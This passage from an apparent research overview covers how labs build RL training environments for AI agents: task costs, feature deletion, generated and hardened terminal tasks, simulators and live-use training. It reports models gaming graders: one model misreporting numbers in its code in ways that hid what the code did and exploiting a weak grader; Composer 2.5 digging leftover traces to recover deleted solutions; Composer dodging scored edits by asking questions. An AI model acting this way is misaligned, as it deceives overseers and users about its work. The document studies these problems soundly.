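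In peralice's set of environments that tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. In the few cases that the graders flagged, the model had misreported numbers in its code in ways that hid what the code did. These cases looked like false alarms at first because the model's account of its work seemed honest.

peralice also tried an ordinary terminal task with a known flaw in its grader, which nobody had built as a trap. Fable 5.2 exploited it by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. From this and other checks, peralice tentatively concludes that the model exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at avoiding recognizable traps. A single task can't establish that, but it shows why a lower cheating rate on purpose-built tests may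 overstate the improvement. A more convincing fall would show up in work that agents had done for real users, with reviewers who examined the finished product and the record of how the agent made it.

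## Can enough good environments be made?

Good environments are hard to produce in large numbers because it takes many rounds of checking to make a grader that models can't easily fool. Labs have four main ways to get more practice for their agents: pay experts to build tasks, have models generate tasks, train a model to imitate the software, or train the agent on what happens when customers use it.

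### What experts charge

Several people interviewed for Barber and Denain's January 2026 article said one task costs $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Copying the software costs another $20,000 to $300,000. A $300,000 copy adds $1,000 per task if it supports 300 tasks, and $10,000 per task if it supports only 30. Suppliers therefore have a reason to fit many tasks into each copy, although He and colleagues found that new worlds helped agents more than new tasks did.

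Two founders said independently that exclusive deals, which keep a task from a lab's rivals, cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Some labs build environments themselves, which avoids the suppliers' margins and keeps the labs' training priorities secret.

The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, but suppliers might not be able to make that many good ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't that hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at a smaller lab wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just having language models write the tasks.

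More recent spending figures show that demand for expert work is growing fast, but not how much of it goes into environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that the data supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build AI models, but Mercor sells experts' judgements of models' answers as well as environments. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data companies.

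### When a cheap task is a false economy

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue that labs should pay more for each task, because the compute they spend on a task can cost far more than the task itself. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully built tasks, so it would benefit if labs paid more.

They expected an attempt at a frontier task to run to about 500,000 tokens by the summer of 2026. They reached that figure by taking the 100,000 tokens that they saw in 2025 and applying Epoch AI's estimate that transcripts were growing fivefold each year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model, because a lab that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that output. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task. Labs also reuse tasks in several experiments and training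 runs, and five uses bring the total to

$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 15 \times 64 \times 5 = 2{,}400 \text{ dollars}.$$

Suppose a lab can choose between a task that costs $100 and one that costs $2,400, and training on either requires $2,400 of compute. The second task costs 24 times as much to buy, but the totals with compute are $2,500 and $4,800, so the more expensive task is the better buy if the model learns about twice as much from it.

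This reasoning is sound, but the $2,400 depends on uncertain inputs. Erdil and colleagues took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the compute cost to $600. Token prices also vary widely. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, charged $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version of its model Composer 2.5. At that price and with 64 attempts, the compute would cost $400, and a model would have to learn 5.6 times as much from the expensive task as from the cheap one for the expensive task to be worth buying. Erdil and colleagues also give no measurements of how much more a model learns from an expensive task, which matters as much as the price of compute.

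### Whether labs chose quality

In the same August 2025 essay, Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would favour quality over quantity within about a year and soon spend a few thousand dollars per task. They expected labs to rely more on full-time experts and less on generated tasks and cheap contract work.

Five months later, Barber and Denain reported prices that were mostly no higher than $2,000 per task, somewhat below the prediction. No later prices per task seem to be public, so it isn't clear whether labs were paying a few thousand dollars per task by August 2026.

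There is better evidence that buyers have become more demanding. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Handshake AI, an American supplier, employs about 800 experts full time. It also describes Chinese model makers testing whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently dropping suppliers whose data doesn't. Testing is useful because an order can pass through layers of subcontractors and, in one pattern Huxiu describes, reach the buyer as 5% carefully made data and 95% padding. A high price therefore doesn't guarantee that much of the money reaches the people doing the work.

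However, labs haven't moved away from generated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, says the company trained that model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Contract work hasn't disappeared either, since Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mechanize seems to have been right that labs would care more about quality, but wrong that this would turn them against automatic generation. Generated tasks can also be demanding if a lab starts from good material.

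### Breaking a program to make a task

One of Cursor's methods, *feature deletion*, starts from working software. For example, a calendar program might have 400 tests, 15 of which check repeating events.

1. **Sourcing.** The lab finds a codebase with a large set of tests, since these will do the grading.
2. **Building.** An agent deletes the code for repeating events and leaves the rest of the program working. The damaged program goes into a container with a request to add repeating events.
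3. **Verifying.** The original program must pass all 400 tests, which shows that the task has a solution. The damaged one must fail the 15 tests and pass the other 385, which shows that a model can't earn a reward by doing nothing.
4. **Filtering.** The model attempts the task several times. The lab discards the task if every attempt succeeds and can save it for later if none does.

This is a small version of the replication training that Mechanize's founders proposed, with old tests in place of a running copy of the original. Unlike a task invented from nothing, each task has a known solution in the deleted code, so the lab can be sure a solution exists even when no current model can find one. Removing a feature is also much easier than writing it, so a model may be able to build tasks that are too hard for it to solve.

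The method can still produce unfair tasks if the old tests rely on function names that the request doesn't mention. The deleted code can also leave traces. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a deleted function's signature (its name, inputs and output) in a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party API, the interface to a piece of outside software. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents. Unless the builder removes such traces, training on the task teaches the model to look for them.

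### How many generated tasks survive

The supply of software with good tests is limited, so other projects generate the whole environment. Gandhi and colleagues had a language model write each terminal task from a random combination of category, difficulty and scenario, such as an engineer reading error logs. The model also wrote a private description of the exact files and results that the graders would need. It then wrote the container and the tests, with up to three rounds of repairs if the container didn't work. Finally, o3 attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers discarded the tasks it never solved, which were roughly half of the total.

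This last filter removes hard tasks as well as impossible ones. If o3 would solve a valid task 2% of the time, the chance that it fails 16 times in a row is $0.98^{16}$, so the filter would remove about 72% of such tasks. That did little harm to Gandhi and colleagues, who were training much weaker models than o3. It would matter more to a lab training the strongest model available, because the lab would have no stronger model to check its hardest tasks.

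Other researchers have filtered generated tasks more strictly. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) starts with the public TMax set and uses GPT-5.4 to judge the quality of each environment. Fan, Yu and colleagues gathered terminal environments from across the web for a Tencent project, described in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026).

| Collection | Candidates | Kept | Main requirements |
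|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' tasks | about 6,500 | 3,255 | o3 succeeds at least once in 16 attempts |
| TMax | 14,399 | about 3,500 | Passes quality checks, and a capable agent can solve it |
| Fan and colleagues' public environments | 47,678 | 127 | Passes quality checks, has a working solution, and is hard for Claude Opus 5 |

The 99.7% of public environments rejected in the last row include many that are sound but easy, because Fan and colleagues also required that Claude Opus 5 fail at least half of its eight attempts and take at least 30 turns on average. A lab training a frontier model would still have to reject the easy ones. *SETA* (2026) presents a newer collection of over 4,500 generated terminal environments as the largest open one for RL, but the table shows that such a count is a poor guide to how many a strong model could learn from.

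### Making existing tasks harder

With so few suitable environments, Fan and colleagues made harder versions of the ones they kept. They define the difficulty of a task using the steps of a typical solution. If $\sigma_{t-1}$ is the situation before step $t$ and $\kappa_t$ is the skill that the step requires, the difficulty is

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \big[-\log p(\sigma_{t-1}) - \log p(\kappa_t \mid \sigma_{t-1})\big],$$

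where $L$ is the number of steps and each $p$ measures how common the situation or skill is in general, not how often a particular model gets it right. A task therefore gets harder if it needs more steps, puts the agent in a rarer situation or calls for a rarer skill.

In the web-service example, a model could add a step by making the service depend on a database that is also broken. It could make the situation rarer by moving the service to an unusual operating system, or require a rarer skill by storing the error log in an obscure format.

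Fan and colleagues' system plans one such change, has a second model review the plan, and then edits the environment. In the edited environment, the reference solution must pass, an empty solution must fail, and a reviewing model must find no faults. The last check is necessary because a reference solution may use information that is not in the request the agent receives. The system then repeats the process on the new version, for up to 15 generations.

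The pass rates of all three models used for testing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, eventually fell to zero at the standard setting. During training, a scheduler introduced the versions in order, moving on once a model succeeded in more than six of eight attempts. This avoids wasting compute on tasks that every attempt fails.

They compared this with two other ways of making tasks harder, using the same number of environments and having Claude Opus 5 build all of them. One method merges several tasks into one, and the other writes new tasks around the trained model's failures. These are the best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks that the researchers kept out of training:

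| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Merging tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing tasks around failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Making tasks harder over generations | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Overall, the last method improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. The scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of about 20 versions of the model saved during training, chosen by their results on the test itself. But this applies to all three methods, so it probably doesn't explain a lead of nearly nine points.

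This is strong evidence that models can now build useful terminal tasks in bulk. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that models were perhaps three years from reliably building good environments on their own, which looks too long for this kind of work. But people reviewed environments during the system's development and turned the faults they found into new checks. Claude Opus 5 is also much stronger than the models that trained on its tasks. Fan and colleagues plan to report results in which the same model builds the environments and learns from them, which would be a better guide to what a frontier lab can do.

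### A model in place of the software

A lab can also have a language model predict how the software would respond, instead of running the real software. When the agent enters a command to restart the web service, the model writes what the terminal would print. The simulation needs no container, can start from any situation someone can describe, and can imitate software the lab has no permission to copy.

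The weakness of a simulator is that it only predicts the response a container would compute. If the agent corrects the port number but the simulator reverts to the old one ten turns later, the agent gets false feedback. Even a simulator that is right 98% of the time at each step would get through a 50-step attempt without a mistake only 36% of the time.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that training doesn't need perfect realism, as long as the simulated experience is varied and actions have sensible consequences. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model with 8 billion parameters that reasons about each action before predicting the next state. The model can look up similar recorded experiences, and it determines at the end of each task whether the agent succeeded. For tasks the agent solves some of the time, DreamGym also generates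 harder versions.

They tested their agents in the real environments. These are the success rates (%) of Llama-3.1-8B after training with GRPO:

| Training | Real steps used | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Simulator only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The simulator was almost as good as the real WebShop, but in ALFWorld it was 2 to 9 points worse than the real environment in all six combinations of model and algorithm tested. The last row shows the most useful result, which is that practice in the simulator followed by a little real practice beat a much larger amount of real practice. The combined method came out ahead in most combinations of model and algorithm, but not all.

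The zero in the second row excludes the recorded steps that Chen and colleagues used to train the simulator. With only 10,000 recorded steps, the simulator was good enough to train a WebShop agent to a success rate above 50%.

A simulator should help most with WebArena, a set of imitation websites, because those sites are slow to run and hard to reset. Simulated training did better there, but from a very low base. The paper's text reports success rates above 30%, but its own table gives 9.1% to 14.5%, so the 30% can only be a relative improvement.

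### What the simulator needs to be told

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes much larger simulators, which learned from more than 10 million recorded attempts in real environments. They cover seven kinds of software, including terminals, search engines and phone apps. The team had GPT-5.2 compare each simulated response with the real one and score it for accuracy, consistency and other qualities. The best simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, which was not specially trained for this task. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search, where predicting responses well requires knowing what is on the web.

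How much the agent improved depended on the simulator. The team turned a small pool of recorded work into 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, which the simulator had not seen in training. The agent's score on a test of OpenClaw tasks rose from 47.9 to 55.0 after it practised in these environments with the Qwen-AgentWorld simulator, but was 47.8 after practice with an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator.

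A good simulator wasn't always enough to improve an agent much. When the team trained an agent to use tools in ordinary simulations, its score fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on Toolathlon and rose only from 21.5% to 24.6% on MCPMark, another tool-use test. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, such as which errors to produce, which results to withhold and what the final state should be, and the scores rose to 36.1% on Toolathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. The instructions made the practice harder, but they also gave the simulator more information about the world it was imitating, so either could explain the gain.

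For search, the team avoided the problem of wrong facts by creating 1,000 fictional settings, each with a consistent database of 300 to 500 rows, such as sales figures for phones that don't exist. The agent couldn't answer from memory or mistake the invented facts for real ones. The simulator also kept search previews vague, so the agent had to open pages to find answers.

After practising in these worlds, an agent scored 50.3% on a real web-search test, up from 34.0%. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine scored 45.6%. The first agent may have done better because it learned to open more pages, from 2.5 per attempt to 4, while the second learned to open fewer because real previews often contained the answer. This is good evidence that harder practice can be more useful than realistic practice, but weaker evidence for simulators themselves, since a lab could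 make a live search engine harder in the same way by shortening its previews.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a newer design meant to stop a simulator from contradicting itself. The simulator keeps a structured record of the current state and must check it, along with rules the researchers extracted from real recordings, before it responds. This makes it more like ordinary software. All these systems depend on records of real environments, so they can give a lab's agents more practice but can't replace the real environments.

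### Learning from live use

Training a model on its interactions with real customers requires no simulation. Cursor described training Composer this way in March 2026. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the user is the hardest thing to simulate, because a container can copy a user's computer but not what the user wants or how they react.

Cursor had already used this method for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simple example. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

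$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It doesn't need several attempts from the same starting point, because silence always scores 0 and serves as the comparison.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which helps users concentrate but isn't a new programming skill.

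Composer does longer jobs, and its feedback is less direct. Cursor collects billions of tokens of conversations and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it. The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best with feedback on the current model. In a comparison between groups of users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give margins of error.

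### What live use can't supply

Cursor can't compare many attempts at the same customer request, because each request happens only once. Tab makes up for this by handling over 400 million requests a day, enough for the effects of luck and unusual users to average out, but few companies have that much use to learn from.

This also limits how well live training can address Dwarkesh Patel's point about local knowledge. Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organizations, which could in principle teach an agent how one laboratory prepares its slides. But Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches. A single laboratory produces very little data, so the places with the most local knowledge may provide too few examples for an agent to learn it.

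The scores are also less clear than a test result. A user may keep an edit because it is good or because they haven't noticed the bug. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring, for example by asking questions to avoid edits that might count against it. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use, because real users complain when they don't get what they want. Users will notice if an agent stops writing code, but they can't complain about a security flaw until someone discovers it, which could take a year.

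Mistakes in live training also harm real customers. On a task with a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts contains about 63 failures. In containers these failures only use up compute, but in live use they would leave about 63 customers with broken software or wrong refunds. A company can't let its agent experiment freely on customers, so live training suits small improvements to things the agent already does fairly well. Live training also yields less feedback as tasks get longer. Cursor usually hears from a user within an hour of suggesting an edit, but expects future agents to work for several hours between replies.

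### Turning real work into tasks

Cursor has therefore used live training alongside simulated environments. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale RL in environments that closely match real problems, using the same harness as the product. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the researcher Federico Cassano says that the simulation must imitate a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake one.

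A company can also take tasks, rather than rewards, from live use. Barber and Denain mention that smaller labs such as Cursor can build training tasks from their users' data. If an agent fails at a real request, the company can copy the starting state into a container, write a grader and train the next model on the task repeatedly. The task keeps the wording and difficulty of the real request, and failures during training don't affect customers. However, the company needs permission to use the data and still has to write the grader.

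Companies without enough users can buy records of other people's work. Huxiu reports that a record of real user behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) in China. A record of a complex job across several tools can cost about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). That is within the price range of expert-built tasks in the United States, even though a record shows only what one person did and has no grader.

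Graders are the main reason supply differs so much between kinds of work. Feature deletion works because the tests already exist, but a slide presentation has no tests. Someone can delete a chart from a finished presentation and ask an agent to restore it, but a good replacement may look nothing like the original. Comparing the two therefore won't give a fair score. For work like this, labs still need people who know the job to decide what counts as a good result.
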